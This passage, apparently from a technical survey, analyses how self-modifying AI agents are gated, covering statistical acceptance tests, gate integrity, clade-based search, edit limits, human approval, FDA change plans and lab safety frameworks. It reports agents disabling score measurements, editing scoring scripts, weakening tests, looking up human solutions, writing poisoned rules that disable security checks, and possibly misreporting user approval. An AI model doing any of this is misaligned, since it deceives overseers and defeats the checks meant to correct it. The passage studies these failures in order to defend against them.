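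This shows that a self-modifying agent can raise its score by disabling the measurement, and that telling it not to may not prevent this. A validation gate that used the score could have accepted the edit, and testing on more tasks would only have made the evidence for the edit look stronger. Sakana AI doesn't report how often this happened, and the behaviour alone doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive.

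Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run on Polyglot, a benchmark that had played no part in its search. The agent solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. This suggests that the gains on SWE-bench were real, because a trick that worked only on SWE-bench's scoring would not have raised the Polyglot score.

Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents frequently weakened test conditions, suppressed error codes or edited scoring scripts within their reach. They also cite coding agents that looked up the human solution in a repository's history. An agent can look up a solution without modifying itself, but self-modification can make the behavior permanent. If an agent adds an instruction to check the history first, and this raises its validation score, the gate will tend to keep the instruction.

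Xu (2026) reports a more reassuring result in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. Four models each rewrote the harness they ran on and could edit any part of it. In the evaluations, Xu added the reference answers and grading tests only after the agent had finished. A script then scanned the run records for suspicious behaviour, and other agents checked what it flagged. They did not confirm cheating in any reported evaluation. This suggests the precautions worked, although a scan can miss behaviour it was not designed to detect.

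These cases concern access to answers or interference with scoring. They don't show whether repeated self-modification makes an agent more likely to recognise tests and behave better during them.

### Guarding the gate

Protecting the scoring program is not enough to protect the gate. In the marker example, an agent could defeat the detector by removing what the detector looked for. The validation data need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin, in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, require validation tasks to be independent draws from one distribution, and permit only operations that preserve this condition, such as adding more random tasks. An agent that discarded the tasks it failed by labelling them faulty would break the condition without changing any task's score.

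Wang and colleagues' guarantee for the Two-Gate rule holds only if the gate remains intact. An agent that tries to raise its own utility may benefit from weakening a gate that blocks its edits, so the gate needs protection, and any protection the agent can edit needs protection in turn. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring changes to it to pass a further gate, but they do not claim to have solved this regress.

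They propose that each change to the gate come with a certificate that every version the agent could reach after the change still fits under a capacity cap. This condition alone would not preserve the guarantee that every accepted edit is an improvement, because a change could keep the cap but remove the validation test, and later edits could then make the agent worse. The certificate would also have to cover the validation test and its data. Some program has to check the certificate, and if the agent can alter that program, those alterations need checking too, so the regress ends only if the agent cannot alter it.

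The protected layer has this role in the Statistical Gödel Machine. Wu and colleagues describe their system as modifying itself within this boundary, not freely rewriting its own verifier. Approval under the old rule does not authorise a change to the layer or to what the score measures. Such a change needs a separate argument that the tests remain valid.

The layer's record of which error allowances have been used matters as much as the scores. Suppose δ is 0.05 and restarting the agent resets the test count, so every test gets the first test's allowance of 2.5%. If 100 worthless candidates each pass with that probability in independent tests, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 92%, even though every task and score is genuine.

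Developers can enforce much of this separation with ordinary computer security. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that an editable harness never control its own permissions, grader or logs. The grader and logs belong in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, and a modified version should never have wider access than its parent. In Xu's system, a fixed interface calls the model, executes commands and records the run, and a check rejects edits to anything outside the harness. Zhang and colleagues likewise keep the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and its rule for choosing parents fixed, but they suggest that future work could let the agent modify these parts of the selection process.

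Written rules are a weak substitute for this separation. In one of Shah and Kathrotia's experiments, an optimizer added a rule telling the agent not to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar repository, the number of runs that ended this way rose from three to six. No runs ended this way with a different harness that enforced checks in code. The numbers are small and the harnesses differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the markers being removed despite instructions not to remove them.

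Read-only storage protects scores and logs from direct tampering, but it cannot protect an agent's memory because the agent must be able to write to it. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks on later tasks. Such rules can pass a gate that has not been tampered with if its score does not measure security. Recording where each memory came from helps developers trace the problem, but mostly after it has occurred.

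Protecting the evaluation also does not ensure that changes are improvements. Xu's system adopted any new version that passed basic engineering checks, without comparing its score with the old version's. The final harness that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for itself scored 9.2 points lower on held-out tasks than the 49-line version it started from, mainly because it deleted conversation history that the agent needed.

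### What remains of the guarantee

If candidates behave differently under test but cannot alter the gate, Wu and colleagues' theorem still holds for the score under test conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change makes the agent better at the tests. To conclude anything about performance in use, developers would also need a limit on how much the agent's behaviour differs between testing and use, and the validation scores do not provide one.

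If the agent can alter the gate, the guarantee no longer holds, even for test performance. Wu and colleagues' proof requires that a worthless candidate pass with a probability no higher than the error allowance, but a candidate that can write its own score may pass every time, however small the allowance. An accepted candidate that has disabled the scoring program can also affect every later decision, whereas an ordinary false acceptance leaves the next test as reliable as before.

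Any claim about a whole run therefore has to include the chance that the agent compromises the gate. By the union bound, the probability of a false acceptance is at most δ plus the probability of such a breach. If δ is 5% and the chance of a breach is 10%, the bound is 15%. Reducing δ to 1% lowers the bound only to 11%, so better security would help more than a stricter statistical test.

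## How much improvement a strict gate gives up

A gate that rejects every candidate never adopts a worse agent, but the agent never improves. Any other gate has to balance the risk of adopting a worse agent against rejecting good changes. In a run with no planned end, it isn't obvious that a gate can keep that risk low in total and still accept improvements indefinitely.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, states the problem as two conditions. At step n, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts a candidate if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the chance that it accepts a candidate if it is safe. The gate should satisfy both:

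- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, so total risk is bounded.
- TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite, so improvement never ends.

The first condition is weaker than it sounds. If the δs are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only 0.64, but if every candidate were unsafe and the decisions were independent, the gate would still have a 50% chance of accepting at least one. The same calculation applies if "unsafe" means "no better than the incumbent", in which case δₙ is the chance of a false acceptance.

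### Why falling risk can end improvement

Scrivens considers a gate that reads some features of each candidate and decides from them. Safe and unsafe candidates overlap, meaning that any features a safe candidate might show could also come from an unsafe one. To lower its risk, the gate must accept only candidates whose features are much more common among safe changes than unsafe ones, and few safe changes have such features. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on integrals, turns this into

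TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where β is less than 1 and C depends on how much the two groups differ.

The values β = 2/3 and C = 2.72 are valid for the example below. With these values, if δₙ falls as 1/n², then TPRₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these bounds add up to less than 10 over an endless run. Scrivens proves that the sum is finite whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided the groups overlap enough. The Statistical Gödel Machine's allowances fall this fast. With δ = 0.05 and features as informative as in the example, a gate using these allowances would accept only about 0.6 good changes on average, however long it ran and even if every candidate were good.

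The theorem does not cover every schedule. If δₙ falls as 1/(n ln² n), total risk is still finite, but the bounds on TPRₙ add up to infinity. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate may then meet both conditions, and it does when features are normally distributed. Scrivens calls the faster schedules the practically relevant ones, but the designer chooses the schedule, so the theorem does not show that every gate of this kind must stop.

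### What a million steps allow

A second theorem covers every schedule over a run of fixed length. Suppose the gate reads one normally distributed number from each candidate, and the average for safe candidates is higher than the average for unsafe ones by Δ standard deviations. This distance is the *separation*. The best gate accepts every candidate above some threshold, and the best way to spend a total risk of B over N steps is to allow B/N at each. The expected number of safe changes accepted is then at most

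N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Dividing a total risk of 1 evenly over a million steps gives each step a risk of one in a million. A standard normal variable falls below −4.75 with that probability. With a separation of 1, the gate accepts a safe candidate with the probability that the variable falls below −4.75 + 1 = −3.75, which is 0.0087%. Over a million steps, the gate would accept about 87 good changes if every candidate were safe, or about 44 if half were. Similarly, a total risk of 1 means one unsafe acceptance on average if every candidate is unsafe.

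The ceiling keeps rising slowly as the run gets longer. It is about 33 at 10,000 steps, so running a hundred times longer multiplies it by only 2.7.

Scrivens tested gates of this kind in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). The main experiments made random changes to a neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. Eighteen gates classified the changes as safe or unsafe using the network's parameters or summaries of them, and Scrivens reports that all failed the two conditions. One fixed gate accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones over 500 steps. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every change after step 42.

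Most of these failures follow from the set-up. A gate with a fixed threshold has a roughly constant error rate, so the sum of its error rates over all steps grows without limit. The measured separations, which were between 0.06 and 0.09 on three standard simulated-robot tasks, are more informative. At a separation of 0.09, the ceiling for a million steps falls from 87 to 1.6, while a gate that accepted candidates at random with the same risk would accept 1.

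### Buying more evidence

The eighteen gates judged candidates without running them, whereas a validation gate runs each candidate on many tasks and can run it on more if the result is unclear. The following calculation, which is not from Scrivens's papers, shows how much this matters. If a gate averages m independent observations of a candidate, each with a separation of 1, the noise shrinks, so the separation grows to √m. The table keeps the risk at one in a million per candidate.

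| Observations per candidate | Separation | Safe candidates accepted | Accepted out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.009% | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 16 | 4 | 23% | 226,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 60% | 597,000 |
| 64 | 8 | 99.94% | 999,400 |

With 64 observations, the gate accepts nearly every good candidate at the same total risk of 1.

A gate can also meet both conditions in an endless run if it slowly increases the number of observations per test. Under the Statistical Gödel Machine's allowances with δ = 0.05, half of the safe candidates would pass if the gate made 4 observations for the first test, 20 for the hundredth and 56 for the millionth. Total risk would never exceed 5%, and the expected number of good changes accepted would grow without limit.

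This is consistent with Scrivens's theorem, which assumes a limit on how different safe and unsafe candidates can look to the gate. Scrivens correctly concludes that combining several classifiers would not help, because they would all use the same features, but collecting more observations removes the limit. In the companion experiments, Scrivens also tested three gates that simulated the changed controller. All three accepted unsafe changes when they could run only short or partial simulations. When they could run the full safety check, two of the three accepted no unsafe changes and still accepted safe ones.

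One validation task provides much less evidence than an observation with a separation of 1. If two versions disagree on 20% of tasks, separating a ten-point gain from no gain by 8 standard deviations takes about 1,280 paired tasks, and a two-point gain takes about 32,000. A strict gate therefore requires many tasks, as run-level error control did, but it does not impose a fixed limit on improvement.

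More testing does not always help, because it may not reveal what makes a change unsafe. Suppose all observations of a candidate share some error, perhaps because the same flawed program scores them, so that any two have a correlation of 0.1. The separation then cannot exceed 3.2, however many observations the gate collects, and at the same risk the gate accepts at most 5.6% of safe candidates.

If no test contains the hidden trigger, or the agent always recognises tests, the separation is zero however many tasks the gate runs. The gate can then reduce its risk only by rejecting safe and unsafe candidates at the same rate. Scrivens's ceiling describes this case well, and even its example with a separation of 1 is optimistic.

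### Proving safety in a small region

Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a *verifier*, which accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Start with parameters θ₀ that are known to be safe on a fixed list of scenarios. Let m be the margin, such as the closest the robot comes to an obstacle.
2. Find a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance x changes the robot's path by at most Lx. L is called a Lipschitz constant.
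3. Accept any new parameters that lie within a distance r = m/L of θ₀.

Inside this region, the path can't move far enough to reach an obstacle, so the gate never accepts a change that is unsafe on those scenarios. Checking a candidate only requires measuring a distance. When the system reaches the edge of the region, it can run the full safety check again and build a new region around its current parameters, which Scrivens calls *ball chaining*.

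The verifier classifies candidates by measuring a distance and comparing it with a threshold, although Scrivens presents it as a different kind of gate that escapes a limit on all classifiers. It escapes the limit because the region contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, so the two groups don't overlap there. Any classifier that knew θ₀ and r could do the same.

The method also works only for small changes. Scrivens compares the classifier's 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a verifier, but the second figure assumes that half of the candidates fall inside the region. For the robot controller, getting half inside required random changes about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. At the larger size, the verifier would accept fewer than one candidate in a million.

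Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Only 147,456 of them, in an added component, could change. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 random versions inside the region were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it. The reported true positive rate of 35.2% is the 50 safe versions inside the region divided by all 142 safe versions, so it depends on how many versions Scrivens sampled inside and outside the region.

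Fifty safe samples show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. The claim of zero risk depends on the Lipschitz constant, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by five for safety. That margin may be too small, because for a nearly linear function of 147,456 parameters, the steepest slope found in 100 random directions would typically be about 1/140 of the true maximum. Training tends to move along steep directions, which random changes almost never do. Scrivens gave the GPT-2 region some protection by capping its radius at 2.53 instead of using the formula's value of about 97.

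In the companion paper's largest test, Scrivens trained the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. The region covered 158 of them, and each of the other 42 triggered a safety check of ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts per check. The region covered a similar share of steps, but the model failed 20 of its 49 safety checks and was unsafe at the end. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the method works with any safety test, but a gate that accepts only safe versions should not end with an unsafe model.

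The guarantee is strongest for small networks. Scrivens derived Lipschitz bounds mathematically for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters and found no unsafe version in samples from their regions. Even so, chaining can leave too little room for further improvement. With obstacles added to a simulated robot arm's workspace, the region's radius in one run shrank from 0.084 to 0.005 over ten rounds, and the reward stopped rising. In another of the five runs, where the constants were again estimates, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks.

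Both papers are preprints by a single author, and neither tests changes to an agent's instructions or code. A small edit to either can change the agent's behaviour completely, so a verifier has no obvious distance to measure. Scrivens also lists discrete changes among the cases the impossibility result may not cover.

### Changes that pay off later

More evidence lets a gate accept more of the changes that improve the agent immediately. It doesn't help the gate accept a *stepping stone*, a change that makes the agent worse at first but leads to a better agent later, because more accurate testing only shows more clearly that the change lowers the score.

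The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives the best available measurements of how much an agent's current score reveals about its descendants. Wang and colleagues, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, call an agent together with all its descendants a *clade*, a term from biology. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* is the expected true score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in its clade. Writing C(a) for the clade of agent a when the search ends, this is

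CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], with the maximum over all a′ in C(a).

During the search, the system estimates this by pooling the results of an agent and its descendants (its clade). If an agent passes 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 20 of 30, the estimate is 24/40, or 60%. If another agent passes 6 of 10 but its descendants pass only 9 of 30, the estimate is 15/40, or 37.5%. The system is more likely to modify the first agent again, even though that agent itself scored lower.

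At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on a single task. It creates agents slowly enough that after 800 tests it has about 55. It chooses which agent to modify by drawing a random score for each agent's clade from the range that fits the results so far, then picking the highest. Clades with few results have wide ranges, so they are still picked sometimes. It chooses which agent to test next with a similar draw based only on each agent's own results.

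Wang and colleagues tested whether current scores predict future ones by correlating each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. They used search trees from three systems: their own, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that always modifies the best version so far.

| Predictor of the best descendant's score | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
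|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled clade score, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

To keep the comparison fair, the pooled score left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the advantage on SWE-bench almost disappears (0.51, against 0.44 for SICA), while on Polyglot it grows.

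An agent's own score explains only about 8 to 20% of the variation in how good its best descendant is. The link may look weak partly because of the method. Scores from a few tasks are noisy, which lowers any correlation. Early agents also tend to score low and have the most descendants, so one of those descendants is more likely to do well. Each predictor was also tested on a different system's tree. The figures support the claim that a low score is a poor reason to abandon an agent, but they do not measure how often a worse agent is a necessary step towards a better one.

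The final scores are weaker evidence than the correlations. After 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA. All three started at 40%. On Polyglot, they started at 20.3% and reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine led the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks on each benchmark. SICA, whose rule is closest to a greedy gate, came last on both, but on SWE-bench it broke down after 360 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clearest advantage was in computing time. It used less than half as many CPU-hours as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh as many on Polyglot.

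A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the tasks in a related benchmark that the search had not used, the resulting agent scored 40.1% and the starting agent scored 34.8%. The method can produce real improvements, but this run was not compared with one that used a strict gate.

A later system, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), chooses agents by clade in the same way, but also lets an agent learn from how a different lineage handled the same task. A gate that deletes every rejected version would lose that information. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, but the result does not isolate the effect of choosing by clade. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another successor, Group-Evolving Agents, which combines changes from several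 branches.

A gate that requires improvement at every step may also accept a change that raises the score but makes the agent worse at improving itself, since the validation tasks do not measure that ability. If the system keeps only the current version, every later candidate has to start from that worse version.

Wang and colleagues prove that knowing every agent's true clade metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, so bad intermediate versions do no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a search in a sandbox, but not for an agent already working for users, because every version the gate adopts can cause damage.

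Developers can avoid much of the conflict by applying the strict gate only to deployment. The search can keep weaker versions in an isolated archive and build on them, while the gate compares only the finished candidate with the version in use. If one edit loses five points and the next gains fifteen, a gate at every step would probably reject the first, and the search would never reach the second. A gate at deployment would measure only the combined gain of ten points, which is also easier to detect. Testing less often also uses up the error allowance more slowly. The guarantee for adopted versions stays the same as long as the tasks in the final test were not used in the search.

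## How other forms of approval compare

A validation gate gets its evidence by running the candidate on tasks. A developer can also limit what the candidate may change, require a proof, ask a person for approval, or let someone outside the organisation decide. These methods use different evidence, so they miss different errors.

### Limits on what may be edited

If an agent cannot change a component, its proposals cannot damage that component, however well they score. This limit requires no test tasks and does not weaken as edits accumulate, but someone has to decide in advance what to protect.

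*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes SEA, a system that Sengupta built at JPMorgan Chase around limits of this kind. It has four layers.

| Layer | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A language model that the system reaches only through text | Never |
| Adapter | The chances of choosing each of a few short strategy instructions, such as one asking for the smallest possible edit | After each round, towards instructions that worked |
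| Harness | System prompt, tools, step limits, memory and a library of routines | Through gated edits |
| Controllers | The gates, the error budget and a log of every decision | They run outside the agent |

With five instructions to choose from, the adapter is just five numbers, so SEA can calculate how far an update moves the agent. It also caps the size of each step.

The gate for harness edits runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks. In simplified notation, it accepts the candidate if

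(lower confidence bound on the gain) − s · W ≥ −t.

W measures how far the edit moved the distribution of scores, t is a tolerated loss, and s is an assumed sensitivity. The middle term corrects for edits that change the tasks on which the agent is later judged. If an edit raises every score by 10 points, W is 10 points, and with s = 0.3 the correction subtracts 3 points from the measured gain. W is never smaller than the average measured gain, so if s is 1 or more, no edit can pass unless t is above zero. The designer has to choose s because any estimate SEA made during a run would come with no guarantee.

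The gate also has a fixed error budget δ₀ for the whole run. The k-th test gets

δ₀ / [3.39 · k · ln²(k + 1)].

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 3.1 percentage points, the tenth 0.026 and the hundredth 0.0007, much as in the Statistical Gödel Machine. Sengupta notes that replacing the constant 3.39 with 2, the obvious choice, would spend 1.69 times the budget.

Each statistical tool in SEA has a published guarantee, but nobody has proved that the combination is safe when the proposer can exploit weaknesses in the test and each edit changes the data. The "certificates" in the title are log entries for auditing a run afterwards, not proofs that an edit was safe.

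The experiments don't settle the question either. Sengupta used 52 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and switched the edit gate off in the main runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, while the other controllers together took about seven. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, the agent solved 29 tasks with all the algorithms off and 34 with the main set on. With only the edit gate on, it solved 36, the most in the study, but the gate accepted no edits, so the agent was running the same configuration that had solved 29. Two runs of one configuration therefore differed by seven tasks, more than the five-task gain credited to the algorithms.

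A smaller part of SEA gives better evidence for testing repairs before adopting them. About half of the proposed code edits failed to apply, and an engineer would have guessed that stray formatting marks were the cause. SEA tried removing the marks on 34 recorded failures and rejected the repair because it fixed none of them.

With the base model frozen, the gates can select only among behaviours it already produces, and every configuration failed on the same 10 of the 52 tasks. Limiting edits to text restricts improvement further. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, argue that no change to a prompt can repair a fault in the code that routes messages or stores a session. Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar trade-off in barring changes to the optimizer, which makes the search more predictable but may rule out better search tools.

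Edit limits also work only if the boundary covers every route to the protected part. An agent that can't edit its permission check but can write its own tools could write one that deletes files without calling the check. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that creating a capability should not give the agent the authority to use it. In practice, the operating system has to restrict what the agent's programs can do, as well as which files the agent can edit.

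### Human approval and what rollback cannot undo

MOSS, the system that Cai, Zhang and colleagues built, draws the boundary much more widely and relies on a person at the end. It rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through services such as Slack. One cycle works as follows:

1. MOSS collects stretches of conversation in which the agent did badly. A periodic scan finds some, and the user can flag others.
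2. An external coding agent diagnoses the failures, plans a fix and writes it. Separate stages review the plan and the code.
3. Temporary copies of the new version retry the failed tasks, without access to the user's data, and another stage grades the results.
4. If the results are good enough, MOSS notifies the user and waits. The user can ask to see the plan, the code changes and the scores.
5. After approval, MOSS replaces the running agent and checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three good checks in a row make the change permanent. Otherwise, MOSS restores the last version known to work.

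A human reviewer can notice problems that no score covers, such as a change that would annoy customers or break a law. But approval is only reliable if the reviewer understands the change, and many users of a chat assistant could not assess the fix in the reported experiment, which added 177 lines across three files. If a loop produces 20 candidates a day and each takes half an hour to read, reviewing them all takes ten hours, so it makes sense to run a validation gate first and send people only the candidates that pass.

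MOSS also has a gate integrity problem, even though a person is nominally in charge. The user typically approves an update by telling the agent, which then runs the command that installs its own replacement. Unless something else confirms the user's decision, an agent that misreported it could approve its own successor.

The experiment did not test human approval, because the researchers had the system acknowledge the request automatically. MOSS's average score on four auditing tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 in one cycle. Those tasks had also prompted the change, so the result shows that the change repaired known failures, but not that it improved performance on new tasks. Cai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MOSS, note in their later theory of reliable adoption that approval and health checks can let through an agent that does worse on tasks it used to solve.

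The automatic rollback applies only when a new version fails its first checks. These checks confirm that the program is running and responding, so they would catch a crash but not an agent that responds and deletes the wrong files.

Even a successful rollback restores only software. MOSS carries the user's conversations, memory, credentials and settings over to each new version unchanged. If a faulty version writes a false rule into memory, restoring the old program leaves the rule in place. Wei and colleagues argue that recovery in general has to include skills, memories and caches derived from the bad version. A rollback also can't recall data that the agent has already sent to someone else. They also note that it can't reverse wear on a robot, undo an injury the robot caused, or recover a patient's missed treatment window. For actions that can't be undone, they recommend keeping emergency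 stops, force limits and authorisation checks where the agent can't edit them.

### Proof, and trusting a successor

For most changes to a language-model agent, nobody can write the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires, and Scrivens's region verifier covers only small changes to parameters. A valid proof rules out every violation of the property it covers, including rare ones that testing would miss. It guarantees nothing about other properties, and it holds for the real system only if the axioms describe that system.

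There is a further difficulty when the successor will approve later changes by its own proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T and acts only when T proves that an action is safe. It considers a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee every proof that the successor will find, so it needs a general principle:

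If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

A sound T cannot prove, for every action, that if T proves the action safe then it is safe, even though this principle looks harmless to anyone who already trusts T. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. If T could prove the principle for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

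The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T can prove that system sound. The successor faces the same problem and must choose a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the last. Researchers have found partial solutions for idealised agents.

A validation gate avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the successor's reasoning. It runs the successor on tasks, and anything the successor later proposes has to pass the same external test. However, the evidence covers only the behaviour tested.

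### Medical software: approving the plan in advance

The makers of diagnostic software often want to retrain their models, and a new regulatory submission for every significant change would be slow. In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the product. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

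- **A description of modifications**, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **A modification protocol**, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The manufacturer can release an update without a new submission if the update fits the plan's description of allowed changes and passes the tests in its protocol. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. The description therefore limits what can be edited, and the protocol acts as a validation gate whose pass mark the FDA has reviewed. The manufacturer still runs the tests, so the FDA depends on it to follow the protocol.

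The law also guards against one form of bio-creep, the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues studied. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. For that comparison, a maker must use the version of the existing device that the FDA originally authorised, not one changed later under a plan.

These plans suit foreseeable changes, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new machine. The guidance recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. A self-modifying agent is useful largely because it finds changes nobody listed, so a plan narrow enough for a regulator to assess would exclude much of what the agent might propose.

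### What AI developers require of a successor

No regulator authorises each new general-purpose model in this way. The candidate here may be an entire model, and the company that built it gives the main approval.

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as AI self-improvement, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal advisory group assesses the safeguards, but management makes the final decision. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports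 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models reached external systems during testing.

OpenAI's newer requirements refer to *safety cases*, an idea from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A validation score could be one piece of evidence in such an argument, but the developer would also have to explain why the tests represent real use and what happens if a safeguard fails.

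On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*) and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines do not cover deployment within the company or to customers.

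Several of OpenAI's practical recommendations address problems that also affect validation gates. They include tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress; storing records of agent activity so that nobody can alter them; and automatically pausing a training run when a monitor detects a serious problem.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety cases as a process the company had introduced by 18 November. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording gives the committee a role but doesn't require its approval for every model.

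OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that a developer could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

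The proposed measure is perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity alone would miss the kind of self-improvement that most of these gates apply to, because rewriting the harness around a frozen model can make an agent more capable without changing how well the model predicts text.

Legal requirements also apply mainly to released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, covers models deployed externally and, only in some cases, internal use, for risks from a model circumventing oversight.

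### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators have often received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could cause harm while the company is using it internally, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. For a self-improving system, training the successor is the step that matters most, and a test of the finished successor may not reveal the tampering.

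In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose staff from the consultancy Accenture, according to World Journal's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型「降價」搶客*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

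Apollo's part is the closest to approving a successor. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will look for such attempts in training, evaluations and internal use, and check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

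Assessors have less access than Altman promised. They can't read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four organisations appear able to interview employees, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company also approves the individual assessors.

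The publication terms are stronger. According to Apollo's statement in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

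These rights let outsiders expose a bad decision, which may deter the company from making one, but OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model. Assessors also have limited time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, outside investigators had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

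### The methods side by side

| Method | Evidence | Errors it stops | What it assumes | Main cost | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation gate | Scores on held-out tasks | Changes that lower the measured score | The tasks represent real use, and the agent can't alter the gate | Many test runs, and some good changes rejected | Whoever controls the tasks and the threshold |
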